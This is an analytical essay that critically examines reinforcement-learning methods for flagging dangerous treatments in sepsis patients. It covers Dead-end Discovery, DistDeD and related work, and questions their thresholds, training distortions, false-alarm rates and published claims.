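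The amount of data needed to judge a treatment depends on the size of its effect, not on whether it helps or harms. A treatment that saves 90% of patients when 50% would normally survive stands out after about a dozen uses, as an equally harmful one does. A treatment that raises the death rate from 18% to 20% is as hard to identify as one that lowers it by the same amount. Learning what to avoid needs less data only if the records contain more large harms than large benefits. This is doubtful for sepsis, because doctors already avoid doses they know to be disastrous, so those doses seldom appear in the records.

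The middle row of the table is closest to how the method works. Fatemi and colleagues set their red and yellow thresholds at D-values of −0.25 and −0.15, which correspond to lowest achievable death rates of 25% and 15%. Telling these two rates apart takes about 120 uses of one treatment in one kind of patient, even if the best possible care followed.

Proving that death is certain is harder still, because no number of deaths can fully prove it and one survivor disproves it. If 20 out of 20 patients die after a treatment, the true survival rate could be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). It would take 299 deaths in a row to show that fewer than 1% survive. Repeating this for each of the 25 treatments in a single state would take nearly 7,500 deaths.

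### Few deaths to learn from

The sepsis study by Fatemi and colleagues has 1,881 deaths among 19,611 patients, counting only patients who died within 48 hours of their last observation. Tang and colleagues used the same database but counted all deaths in hospital, and had 2,883 among 20,940 patients. Fatemi and colleagues' training data included 1,509 of the 1,881 deaths, or about 60 per treatment if doctors' last choices had been spread evenly across the 25 treatments.

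Other sepsis researchers have had the same shortage. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) describes a network that predicts death from a patient's current state and helps to train a treatment program. The imbalance between deaths and survivors was a significant challenge in training the network.

Fatemi and colleagues compensate by showing their networks more deaths. Each training batch consists of 62 steps drawn at random from all patients, plus two drawn only from the final steps of patients who died. If every stay lasted the full 72 hours, the random part would contain a death in about one batch out of three, so the two extra steps make deaths about seven times as common. (For shorter stays the factor is smaller.)

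This helps the networks learn from deaths, but it also distorts the probabilities. Suppose ten similar patients receive the same treatment and one dies within four hours, so the risk of immediate death is 10%. If the fatal step appears seven times as often as each of the others, the network trains on seven deaths for every nine survivals and learns a risk of about 44%. A D-value trained in this way is no longer the lowest achievable probability of death. The distortion may offset some of the optimism that comes from taking a maximum, but the two errors need not be equal. Comparing the two networks would not reveal the distortion, because both train on batches of this kind.

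The networks can learn from so few deaths only because they pool data from patients who look alike, though those patients may be less similar than they appear. To judge a whole state, Fatemi and colleagues use the median of the 25 treatment values instead of the highest, because the median is less sensitive to one bad estimate. But a median of −1 doesn't always mean that the patient is in a dead-end. If 13 treatments are certainly fatal and the other 12 would save the patient, the median is still −1.

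### Ranking by risk yields a recommendation

Learning a D-value involves much the same optimisation as learning what to do, because a D-value assumes the best later care. The treatment with the highest D-value has the lowest risk of death, so a program that had learned the true D-values for all 25 treatments would already have learned which one is best for survival.

Fatemi and colleagues themselves use the values this way. To argue that doctors had safer options, they compare the treatment each patient received with the one ranked fifth out of 25.

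In practice, the two approaches differ in the effect of a mistake. If the network greatly overrates a dose that doctors almost never give, a program that recommends the highest-valued treatment will pick that dose. A program that only issues warnings won't flag it, and doctors will probably carry on as before. Warnings also tend to concern treatments that doctors are considering or have just given, for which the records are usually fuller. Advice on what to avoid is therefore probably safer, even if the values behind it are no easier to learn.

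The protection works in only one direction, because if the network underrates a good treatment, a warning may drive doctors to a worse one. The program's values also assume that the best care will follow, but the program never names the best treatment, so it doesn't help doctors deliver that care. Under ordinary care, a treatment with a D-value of −0.10 could therefore carry a risk well above 10% without being flagged.

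Before the dead-end paper, Tang and colleagues studied this problem with a method that sits between recommending treatments and warning against them. Their program offers clinicians a set of treatments that are nearly as good as the best, so that a doctor can choose among them on other grounds, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. Including every treatment whose optimal value is within, say, 5% of the best could lead to much larger losses overall, because those values assume perfect choices afterwards, while the program lets doctors make a slightly imperfect choice each time. If doctors lose 5% at each of 18 steps, they keep only about 40% of the value they could have achieved.

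Tang and colleagues solve this by valuing each treatment as if the doctor will always pick the worst option from the sets offered later. They prove that this works when a patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Without those conditions, a suitable collection of sets may not exist.

Tang and colleagues tested this approach on the Boston sepsis records, allowing only treatments that doctors had given at least five times in a state. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the estimated value of the sets of acceptable treatments was 84 or 90, depending on the estimator. The single best treatments scored about 92 on both estimators, and the patients' actual outcomes averaged 73. They warn that such estimates from past records have serious limitations.

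In some states, the program rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to much the same outcome. These states could be dead-ends, although the method was not designed to find them. The two options would also be rated about equally for patients who would recover either way.

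The set also handles severity better than a fixed warning threshold. If a patient has a 30% risk of death even with the best possible care, every treatment has a D-value below −0.25, and the program gives them all a red flag, including the best. For another patient, the best treatment carries a 2% risk and the doctor's choice carries 14%, seven times as much, yet neither gets even a yellow flag. Comparing the treatments would catch this error, but it requires the ranking that learning only what to avoid was meant to make unnecessary. Tang's method has its own weakness with the sickest patients. When even the best value is negative, which roughly means that death is more likely than survival, the program falls back on the value of the single best treatment.

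### Learning from bad examples in other fields

Experiments with simulated robots can test the claim more directly, because researchers can run the learned behaviour and see whether it works. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained programs on 18 fixed datasets from tasks such as running, opening a door and using a hammer. Each dataset had one expert demonstration, ten demonstrations labelled as bad, and a large unlabelled mixture containing 30 more expert runs. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, their method averaged 78.8 without the bad examples and 94.1 with them.

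Bad examples carried information, but it was difficult to use. Two other methods that learned from bad examples averaged 19.5 and 9.2, less than the 26.4 from copying the unlabelled mixture. The method of Hoang and colleagues rewards the learner for resembling the expert and for differing from the bad examples. They prove that the resulting optimisation problem is well behaved (convex) only if the bad examples are weighted no more heavily than the good ones. Intuitively, most of the ways to differ from a bad example are also bad.

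The method in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to learning only what to avoid. It can learn from rejected actions alone, by making them less likely while staying close to a reference policy. If it doesn't stay close, learning can quickly collapse. In an offline test, a simulated robot learned to stack blocks from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. The researchers labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. Copying all the attempts scored 24, and learning only from the accepted actions scored 27. Copying all the attempts while moving away from the rejected actions scored 77, and also learning from the accepted actions raised this to 93.

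This is the best evidence for the avoidance claim, and it resembles the medical proposal, which starts from doctors' usual practice and removes flagged treatments. But Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the data to make the effect strong. They also obtained the labels from a value function trained on all 140,000 attempts, good and bad, so the program could learn easily from the rejected actions only after another program had identified them.

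Other recent work on robots also combines failures with good examples:

- *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses successful journeys to guide the robot's actions and collisions only to mark unsafe regions, because treating the two alike often makes navigation less safe.
- Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, used only negative feedback in their tests of simulated walking, hopping and swimming, but the programs also learned from 10 to 50 demonstrations of the desired behaviour.
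- *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) pairs 20 demonstrations of each task and 120 of recovery from near-failure with between 20,000 and 200,000 recorded steps containing failures. The researchers produced the failures by adding random noise to a robot's actions, which no hospital could do to its patients.

Hospital records have a further weakness as examples of what to avoid, because a death labels the whole stay, not any one treatment. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) addresses a similar problem in robotics, where someone has marked entire runs as undesirable without saying which step was at fault. It treats each run as a bag of examples and learns to pick out the risky steps. *OSIL* (2026), by the same researchers, infers a penalty for each step in another way. Both methods rely on the marked runs containing behaviour to avoid, but a hospital stay that ends in death may contain none,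 since a patient can die of sepsis after receiving the right treatment at every step.

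## What did the method find in patients with sepsis?

Dead-end Discovery raised few flags for patients who survived, but more and more for patients who died as the end of their records approached. Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on 2,942 patients whose records they had kept out of training. Twenty-four hours before the end of the records, 12.2% of the treatments that non-survivors received had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those that survivors received. This difference doesn't show that the flags found dead-ends, because a red flag starts at an estimated 25% risk of death, while a dead-end means certain death.

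### From the game to the hospital

The researchers first checked the method on Life-Gate, the grid game where thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead-ends from the other squares. Each turn in the dead-end zone has a 70% chance of moving the player towards a death gate, so a player five squares from the gate has about seven turns left on average.

On a square just outside the zone, a drift pushes the player into it 40% of the time. Whatever the player does, the risk of death is at least 40%, so the D-value is −0.40 or lower. If the player has a good chance of escape, the value stays above −0.7, and that threshold correctly does not flag the square. The looser threshold of −0.2, which the researchers suggested for early warnings, would flag it.

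For patients, they set the red threshold at −0.25, close to the early-warning level in the game. A red flag could therefore mean that a patient is near a dead-end or already in one.

### Three networks and 19,611 patients

The patients were adults in MIMIC-III who had presumed sepsis and at least 12 hours of intensive care. Subramanian and Killian published the code that selects them, *mimic sepsis*, which is a corrected version of the code behind the AI Clinician. Their code keeps the records from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis until 48 hours after it. The patients' median age was 66. Doctors gave fluid to 91% of patients and a vasopressor to 29%, and 48% were on a ventilator.

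Fatemi and colleagues averaged the readings within each four-hour step and filled gaps with values from similar records. They then trained three neural networks.

The first network is a recurrent network that builds the patient's state by reading the record in order and updating a running summary at each step. During training, extra layers predict the next window's readings from this summary and the current treatment. A summary that predicts these readings well should contain most of what matters about the patient. The researchers tried summaries of 4 to 256 numbers and chose 64 based on prediction accuracy.

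The other two networks use this summary to estimate the D-values and R-values of the 25 treatments. The researchers trained them with double DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses one copy of a network to choose the best next treatment and another to estimate its value. If the first copy overrates a treatment by chance, the second is less likely to overrate it too. This helps little with treatments missing from the records, because neither copy was trained on data about them. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation error probably remains, and that newer methods designed for offline learning could improve the results.

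They trained the networks on 75% of the patients, used 5% for validation and reported results on the other 20%, which included 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors.

The dose that the doctors gave gets a red flag if its D-value is below −0.25 and its R-value is below 0.75. The yellow thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85. The researchers also flag the patient's state by applying the same thresholds to the median of the 25 values from each network.

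Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the values for survivors and non-survivors. They report that the red thresholds minimise both false positives and false negatives. According to the appendix, the histograms show the test patients, and the team measured the error rates on the same patients. Some of the separation between survivors and non-survivors may therefore be specific to these patients, and the thresholds would probably do a little worse on new ones. The effect is unlikely to be large, since the thresholds are round numbers, but the team could have chosen them using the 980 validation patients instead.

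### Flags in the last three days

The appendix gives the percentage of patients with a red flag at six times before the end of the record. It doesn't give counts, but the percentages for non-survivors are consistent with the whole-number counts below. Patients with shorter records are missing from the earlier rows.

| Hours before the end | Non-survivors with a record | Red flag on their state | Red flag on their treatment | Survivors: state | Survivors: treatment |
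|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 185 | 5 (2.7%) | 5 (2.7%) | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 246 | 26 (10.6%) | 30 (12.2%) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 258 | 38 (14.7%) | 33 (12.8%) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 269 | 48 (17.8%) | 36 (13.4%) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 273 | 60 (22.0%) | 55 (20.1%) | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Four hours before death, the method had not flagged most of the patients who died. Of the 273 non-survivors, 213 had no red flag on their state. Another 17.6% had a yellow flag, which covers the band between the two sets of thresholds, so about 60% had no flag at all.

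Fatemi and colleagues write that 2.7% of non-survivors had entered unavoidable dead-end trajectories up to 48 hours before death. This is the best-known claim about dead-ends, but it is based on five of 185 non-survivors, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

The result also changed when the researchers trained the networks on slightly different data. An earlier version of the paper (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used 47 variables. The final version omits three of them: the fluid given in the last four hours, the total fluid so far and the highest vasopressor dose. At 48 hours, the earlier networks gave a red flag to the states of seven non-survivors and the treatments of ten, compared with five for each in the final version. The 24-hour figure for treatments barely changed, from 11.8% to 12.2%.

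The two networks also disagreed often. If both were right, their paired thresholds would always flag the same treatments. At 24 hours, the D-network flagged 40 of the non-survivors' treatments and the R-network flagged 41, but only 30 were the same. At 48 hours, at least one network flagged 21 treatments, and both flagged five of them. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms. At 24 hours, the share of survivors with a flagged treatment was 1.1% for the D-network alone, 1.2% for the R-network alone and 0.6% for the two together.

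### Did the flagged treatments do harm?

Fatemi and colleagues describe the 12% as treatments that reduced terminally ill patients' chances of survival. The figure refers to 30 treatments at a single four-hour step. A red flag on a treatment doesn't mean another treatment would have been safer, because every treatment can fall below the threshold when a patient is very sick.

Twenty-six of the 246 non-survivors had a red flag on their state at 24 hours. If all of them also had a red flag on their treatment, only four patients received a flagged treatment while the median treatment was still acceptable. The study doesn't report how many patients had both flags, which would help distinguish dangerous treatments from severe illness.

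At eight hours, the table gives some evidence that doctors chose better than the median treatment. There were 48 flags on states and 36 on treatments, so at least 12 patients in a flagged state received a treatment that the networks rated acceptable.

Public accounts described the result in stronger terms. MIT News reported that about 12% of the treatments given to patients who died were detrimental. Microsoft suggested that any reduction in the more than 200,000 annual sepsis deaths in US hospitals could save possibly tens of thousands of people. Twelve percent of 200,000 is 24,000, but that many lives would be saved only if every flagged treatment had caused a death that a better one would have prevented, which the study did not test.

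### How often was a flag right?

The test data had more than nine survivors for every non-survivor, so even false positive rates of 0.2% and 0.6% can mean that a large share of the flags were wrong. The appendix doesn't give the number of survivors whose records were long enough to count at each time. If their records were about as long as the non-survivors', roughly 1,750 survivors were left at 48 hours. At a rate of 0.2%, three or four of them would have had a red flag on their state, along with the five non-survivors. The flag at 48 hours would then have been right a little more than half the time.

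The method did better closer to the end. Under the same assumption, two or three survivors and 26 non-survivors had a flagged state 24 hours before the end, so about nine in ten patients with a flagged state died. About 14 survivors and 30 non-survivors had a flagged treatment, so roughly two in three of those patients died.

These rates are measured at fixed times before the end of each patient's record, and a doctor can't know in advance when the record will end. In use, the program would check the patient every four hours, so a survivor with a 72-hour record could be falsely flagged at any of 18 checks. The rates at each step therefore understate the share of survivors who would be flagged at least once.

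The first-flag analysis comes closer to what a doctor would see. Fatemi and colleagues looked at when each test patient was first flagged red or yellow, and kept patients with at least 24 hours of records before that flag and 16 hours after. Of these 151 patients, 77 survived and 74 died, a death rate of 49%, compared with 9.6% among all the test patients. A fivefold increase in risk is useful to a doctor, but the 77 survivors can't have been in a dead-end when they were flagged.

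The 49% is uncertain. The analysis excludes patients who died within 16 hours of their first flag, which probably lowers the figure, and survivors whose records ended within that time, which raises it. Both versions of the paper also give 77 and 74, although the networks and the other flag counts changed between versions, so these two numbers may come from the earlier networks.

A persistent red flag was a stronger sign that a patient would die. In the final version, 32.6% of non-survivors stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. If these percentages refer to all the test patients, that is about 92 non-survivors and 13 survivors, so nearly nine in ten patients with such a long red flag died. In the earlier version, the figures were 24.6% and 0.7%.

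The 32.6% is hard to reconcile with the table, in which only 22.0% of non-survivors had a red flag on their state four hours before the end. Many patients may have had a red flag for more than eight hours and then lost it, or the researchers may have counted some patients more than once, because a patient could have several such spells. If patients did lose the flag, it was not marking a dead-end, since patients cannot leave one. Only 13.9% of non-survivors had a red flag throughout their last eight hours, and 5% throughout their last 24.

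Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as "mathematical dead-ends with full precision", but their abstract says that they discovered dead-ends in real clinical data. Few intensive-care doctors would doubt that some patients are beyond saving, but the study would need to show that its flags identify those patients. Some flagged patients survived, which is evidence that the flags are often wrong.

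### What happened around the first flag

The researchers lined up the 151 patients by the time of their first flag and plotted their average measurements. Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar values. Both groups' values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, improved slightly after it and then separated, as survivors recovered and non-survivors collapsed. Blood pressure and other vital signs followed a similar pattern, as did SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. Fatemi and colleagues call this the critical point in the patients' care. They argue that the similarity before the flag rules out the explanation that the two groups were different from the start.

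Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers selected and aligned the patients. Everyone in the analysis had gone at least 24 hours without a flag, so both groups had to have fairly safe values during that time. Aligning patients at their first low value also guarantees a fall just before that point. Even if the values only fluctuated at random, the average would dip at the first flag and partly recover afterwards, because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This effect alone may explain the slight improvement after the flag, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a change in treatment.

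The similar SOFA scores are better evidence, because the selection did not depend on them directly. But the averages cover only 151 patients, and the groups could have differed in ways that the score doesn't capture, such as the source of the infection.

Taylor Killian told MIT News that the model is "almost eight hours ahead" of a doctor's recognition of a patient's decline, but the plots don't support this well. Doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors at the downturn, four to eight hours before the flag, so they had apparently already noticed that something was wrong. An alarm based on the downturn itself might come earlier, but the study doesn't report how many false alarms it would raise. The increase in doses is also ambiguous, because the extra treatment could have caused the decline or been a response to it.

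Fatemi and colleagues also compare the value of the treatment that patients received with that of the fifth-best of the 25 treatments, which is the lowest-valued of the safest 20%. The treatments given had clearly lower values, even among patients who survived. The researchers conclude that better treatments were available.

Some gap would appear even if every treatment were equally good. Suppose all 25 have the same true value, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the fifth-highest estimate will then be about 0.09 too high, while the estimate for the treatment the doctors chose will be about right. That gap is more than half the distance from zero risk to the yellow threshold. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had ranked only doses that doctors often gave to similar patients, or had estimated how large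 a gap error alone would produce.

### Case histories

For three of the patients who died, the researchers presented the values alongside extracts from the clinical notes. They argue that the notes confirm that dead-ends exist.

The first patient arrived with pneumonia, and a chest X-ray raised concern about fluid overload. Two later X-rays also showed signs of it. Staff put the patient on a ventilator at step 4. Between steps 5 and 6, the values fell sharply and never recovered. By that evening, the patient's blood pressure had dropped, staff had started vasopressin, and a nurse noted that the family might choose comfort care.

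Fatemi and colleagues point out that the values fell four to eight hours before the presumed onset of sepsis at step 7, a time calculated from the records. But a nurse had written "continue sepsis protocol" at step 2, so staff were already treating the patient for sepsis about 20 hours before that onset. The patient was also put on a ventilator before the values fell. This case does not show an early warning, although the repeated notes about fluid make it a plausible example of a treatment that did harm.

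The second patient had an infected hernia with dying tissue in the abdominal wall. The patient's lungs improved for a time, but blood pressure then stayed low despite large volumes of fluid. By step 9, both the vasopressor and the ventilator were at their maximum. The family later asked for comfort care. An operation might have removed the infected tissue, but the model's treatments do not include surgery.

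The third patient had liver failure and bleeding in the gut. The family agreed at step 5 that staff should not attempt resuscitation, and by step 17 the plan was to remove the breathing tube. The earlier version of the paper includes a fourth patient, whose heart stopped soon after the patient had been sitting in a chair. Staff restarted it but believed the lack of oxygen had damaged the brain. A different dose of fluid could hardly have reversed that damage.

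All of these families discussed limiting treatment, and some chose to, so the notes can't confirm that death was unavoidable. The researchers also chose only patients who died. The records of the dozen or so survivors who were red-flagged for more than eight hours would have been more informative, because each shows how the method can be wrong.

### Does a red flag mean a 25% risk?

If the networks were accurate, a patient given a treatment with a D-value of −0.25 would have a 25% risk of death with the best later care. The training batches contained extra deaths, so D-values can't safely be read as risks of death.

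The size of the distortion depends on how long the stays are, and the earlier estimate of about seven times assumed that every stay lasted the full 72 hours. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from the same database, puts the average at 13.27 steps in its group of sepsis patients. With that average, the 15,688 training patients would have about 208,000 steps, of which 1,509 end in death, or one in 138. The 62 random steps in each batch then contain 0.45 deaths on average. The two added fatal steps bring this to 2.45, so the networks see each death about 5.4 times as often as they should. (The two groups of patients are not identical, so the true factor could be somewhat higher or lower.)

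If a treatment has a true risk p of immediate death, and each death counts w times, the risk that a network learns is

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With w at 5.4, a true risk of 3% becomes 14%, and 6% becomes 26%, so the yellow and red thresholds would correspond to risks of only about 3% and 6% of dying in the next four hours.

The error also accumulates over time, because Q-learning passes inflated values back to earlier steps. Suppose a patient has a 1% risk of death at each of the next 12 steps, whatever the treatment. The true total risk is about 11%, but a network trained on these batches would estimate it at about 47% and raise a red flag. Killian and colleagues kept the extra training on bad outcomes in the 2023 successor to help the networks recognise dangerous situations. It may well do that, but the values would need a correction to serve as probabilities.

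The observed death rates don't simply confirm this inflation, because the networks seem to have understated the risk for patients whose state had a yellow flag at 24 hours. This group included 33 non-survivors and, on the same assumption as before, about 32 survivors. About half of them therefore died, although a yellow flag corresponds to an estimated risk of 15% to 25%.

Two things could explain this. Taking a maximum makes the estimates optimistic, which may outweigh the effect of the extra deaths in the batches. These patients also received ordinary care, while a D-value assumes the best care. We can't separate the two effects using the records, since nobody knows how many patients would have survived under the best care. The values can still rank patients by risk, but the number attached to a flag is not a reliable probability.

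### The median and doses nobody gave

Fatemi and colleagues had good reason to judge a patient's state by the median of the 25 treatment values instead of the highest, because the highest can be far too optimistic when some treatments were rarely recorded. In a version of the *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark that included treatments with as few as five recorded uses, the best policy saved 96% of patients, compared with 77% in the records.

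But the median depends on many ordinary estimates, because it falls below a threshold only when the 13 lowest values do. If doctors use only four or five dose combinations for patients in a given state, most of those 13 values are for combinations that rarely or never appear in the records for that state.

The grid of doses makes this unavoidable for many patients. Only five of the 25 combinations include no vasopressor, and 71% of the patients never received one. For these patients, at least eight of the 13 treatments at or below the median include a vasopressor, and the network has to estimate its effects from other patients, who were usually sicker.

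This can make the median too low. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that reinforcement learning on sepsis records is biased against aggressive treatment, because patients who receive more treatment also die more often. A network with this bias would underrate the vasopressor doses and so make the patient's state look worse than it is. But so few survivors had red flags that the bias can't have caused many false alarms at these thresholds.

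For the sickest patients, the error may go the other way. Doctors rarely leave a patient in severe shock without a vasopressor, so the network must estimate the effect of low doses from patients who were well enough not to need one. It may rate those doses as fairly safe, which would raise the median and hide some patients who are close to death. This could account for part of the 78% of non-survivors whose state had no red flag four hours before the end. Others may have died suddenly, or of something that the 44 variables don't capture.

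Recalculating the median using only treatments that doctors had given at least five times to similar patients, the limit that Tang and colleagues used, would show which flags change. Liu and colleagues estimated how confident their program was in each recommendation and identified the options that were rare in the training data. The dead-end study reports neither kind of check, so a doctor who saw a red flag could not tell whether it was based on doses that similar patients had received or on doses that never appeared in the training data for that state.

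## Does judging treatments by their worst outcomes give earlier warning?

Four hours before death, Dead-end Discovery had not red-flagged the states of 78% of the patients who died. Killian and colleagues argue that the method is too optimistic because a D-value averages over all the outcomes that could follow a treatment. Their successor method, Distributional Dead-end Discovery (DistDeD), learns the full distribution of outcomes and judges a treatment by the worst of them. In patients with sepsis, it gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than Dead-end Discovery. But some of that gain comes from a change of scale, and at its more cautious settings DistDeD also flagged most of the patients who survived.

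### Learning the spread of outcomes

Ordinary Q-learning estimates the average return of each treatment in each state, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is. DistDeD does the latter with a kind of neural network that Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose 100 similar patients receive the same treatment and 30 of them die. If we order the patients from worst outcome to best, the first 30 have a return of −1 and the other 70 have a return of 0. A quantile is the return at a given fraction of the way through this order, so the quantile at 0.1 is −1 and the quantile at 0.5 is 0. The network takes a patient's state and a fraction between 0 and 1, and estimates the return at that point for each of the 25 treatments. Running it at many fractions gives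 the whole spread of estimated returns.

Training resembles Q-learning, except that the program penalises errors unevenly. At place 0.1, it penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where only a tenth of outcomes fall below it. The program does this for 64 random places at each training step. It still picks the best next treatment by average outcome. As before, one network learns from deaths and another from recoveries, with no discounting.

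Dabney and colleagues distinguish chance in the outcomes themselves, such as patients responding differently to the same drug, from doubt about the estimate. The spread of outcomes describes only the first. A treatment that killed 1 of 10 recorded patients has the same spread as one that killed 100 of 1,000, although there is far more evidence about the second. Judging treatments by their worst outcomes therefore adds no caution about thin evidence.

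### The average of the worst outcomes

To turn the spread into a warning, Killian and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. They run the trained network at 1,000 random points and average the lowest results, which means the lowest 350 when α is 0.35. When α is 1, they average all 1,000 and get an ordinary D-value.

The flags work as before, with worst-case averages in place of D-values and R-values. Killian and colleagues set the thresholds at −0.5 for the death network and 0.5 for the recovery network.

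They also prove that the new measure is at least as cautious as the old one. The average of the worst outcomes can't be higher than the average of all outcomes, and the D-value was already a bound on the chance of a dead-end or immediate death. Putting these together gives

$$-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D) \;\ge\; -Q_D \;\ge\; P_D + F_D$$

where Z_D is the spread of returns in the death process. A policy that chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 + CVaR therefore satisfies treatment security.

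The proof is correct but does not show much, because rating every treatment for every patient at −1 would satisfy the same inequality. It compares two summaries of the same distribution, but the two methods train separate networks, which make different errors. The proof therefore does not guarantee that DistDeD's estimate for a particular patient will be lower than the original method's.

### A penalty for treatments doctors rarely gave

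The other new part of DistDeD is a penalty called conservative Q-learning, which makes the estimates more cautious where evidence is thin. Kumar and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to counter extrapolation error. In its usual form, the penalty lowers the estimates for all treatments in a state and raises the estimate for the treatment that the patient received. For a common treatment, the two effects roughly cancel or slightly raise the estimate, while for a rare one the estimate falls. A weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

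A simplified case gives an idea of the size. Suppose that all 25 estimates in some state are about equal, and that the program keeps its values in a table and minimises ordinary squared error. If doctors gave a treatment to a fraction f of the patients in that state, the penalty lowers its estimate by

$$\beta\left(\frac{0.04}{f} - 1\right)$$

where 0.04 is one treatment's even share of 25. With β at 0.035, the value Killian and colleagues settled on, a treatment given to 1% of the patients loses about 0.1, and one given to half of them gains about 0.03. A treatment given to one patient in a thousand would lose more than the entire range from 0 to −1. DistDeD minimises a different error, so its amounts will differ, but the direction is the same.

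The penalty depends on how often doctors chose each treatment in a state relative to the others, not on how many patients reached that state. It also lowers the ratings of rare treatments, whether or not they are dangerous. This matters for flags on a patient's state because the median treatment is often one that doctors rarely give, so the penalty lowers its rating.

### Two outcomes leave only one number to learn

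The worst-case average adds no information about rare disasters in this problem, for a reason the DistDeD paper does not mention. Without other rewards or discounting, a patient's return in the death process is either −1 or 0, so the probability of death p determines the whole distribution of returns. The D-value is −p, so it already contains the same information.

The worst-case average follows directly. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of outcomes consists entirely of deaths, and their average is −1. If p is smaller, deaths make up p/α of that fraction and the rest are recoveries. So

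$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_D) = -\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

For the recovery process, the worst-case average is exactly 1 higher. With α at 0.1, which Killian and colleagues use in their game experiment, the old and new measures compare as follows:

| Lowest achievable risk of death | D-value | Average of worst tenth | Cap from D-value | Cap from worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.10 | 99% | 90% |
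| 5% | −0.05 | −0.50 | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | −0.10 | −1 | 90% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.30 | −1 | 70% | 0 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the risk is below 10%, the new measure multiplies it by ten. Above 10%, it gives every treatment the same value, so a patient whom the best care would save nine times in ten gets the same value as a patient in a dead-end. Choosing the treatment with the best worst-case average would also lead to the same choices as before, except where the new measure gives the options the same value.

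The cap fails in the same region. If a patient's lowest achievable risk of death is 10%, the cap on every treatment is zero, as it is in a dead-end, so the rule forbids all treatment even though the patient will probably survive. Such patients can't be rare in intensive care, since 13.5% of those in the DistDeD study died. Killian and colleagues use the method to raise flags instead of applying the cap, and warn against ever using it alone to exclude patients from treatment.

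All this assumes exact values. A network's output changes smoothly along the line, so it can't jump from −1 to 0 without passing through values such as −0.6 that no patient ever gets. The learned worst-case average is therefore only roughly a rescaled risk, and any difference between it and the learned average beyond that rescaling comes from errors in the network.

### Earlier alarms in the game

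Killian and colleagues first compared the two methods in Life-Gate, the grid game with a zone from which death is unavoidable. They trained both on a million random moves and designed three routes by hand, two of which passed through the dead-end zone. They ran those two routes 10,000 times with some randomness in the moves. DistDeD raised its alarm an average of three steps earlier than the other method.

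The alarm thresholds were −0.5 for DistDeD, with α at 0.1, and −0.15 for the original. By the formula above, these correspond to a 5% and a 15% risk of death, respectively. A player drifting towards danger reaches 5% first, so DistDeD would have given the earlier alarm even if both methods had estimated the risk identically.

But the estimates were probably not identical. The original method raised its alarm only when the player was well inside the zone. Where the drift operates on squares just outside the zone, the true risk is at least 40%, so an alarm set at 15% should go off there. If the bad routes crossed those squares, the original method must have badly underestimated the risk there. Measuring the lead with both alarms set at the same risk would have separated the effect of this error from that of the change of scale.

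### Ten hours earlier, for survivors too

For the hospital test, the researchers used data from MIMIC-IV on 6,188 adults with sepsis in the medical intensive care unit, of whom 836 died. They divided time into one-hour steps instead of four-hour steps. A new kind of network, designed for measurements taken at irregular intervals, encoded 42 items as a state of 55 numbers. The researchers held out about 1,070 survivors and 167 non-survivors for testing.

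DistDeD gave its first warning up to 25 hours before death, and on average about 10 hours earlier than the original method. Killian and colleagues note that its lead over the original was very similar for patients who survived, so those patients got earlier false alarms.

The counts below are calculated from the appendix, which gives the percentage of patients each method never flagged. The second column gives the risk of death at which each flag would appear if the values were exact.

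| Setting | Risk that sets off a flag | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 68 (41%) | 118 (11%) | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 5% | 152 (91%) | 745 (70%) | 17% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.3 | 15% | 141 (84%) | 488 (46%) | 22% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 25% | 129 (77%) | 364 (34%) | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 50% | 97 (58%) | 175 (16%) | 36% |

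With α at 0.1, DistDeD flagged nearly every patient who died, but also seven in ten of those who lived. A flagged patient had a 17% chance of dying, compared with 13.5% for the whole test group, so a doctor would learn very little from the flag. DistDeD was more useful with α at 1, where its flags were right about as often as the original's and it caught 97 of the deaths instead of 68. At that setting, however, it judges treatments by their average outcome rather than their worst ones.

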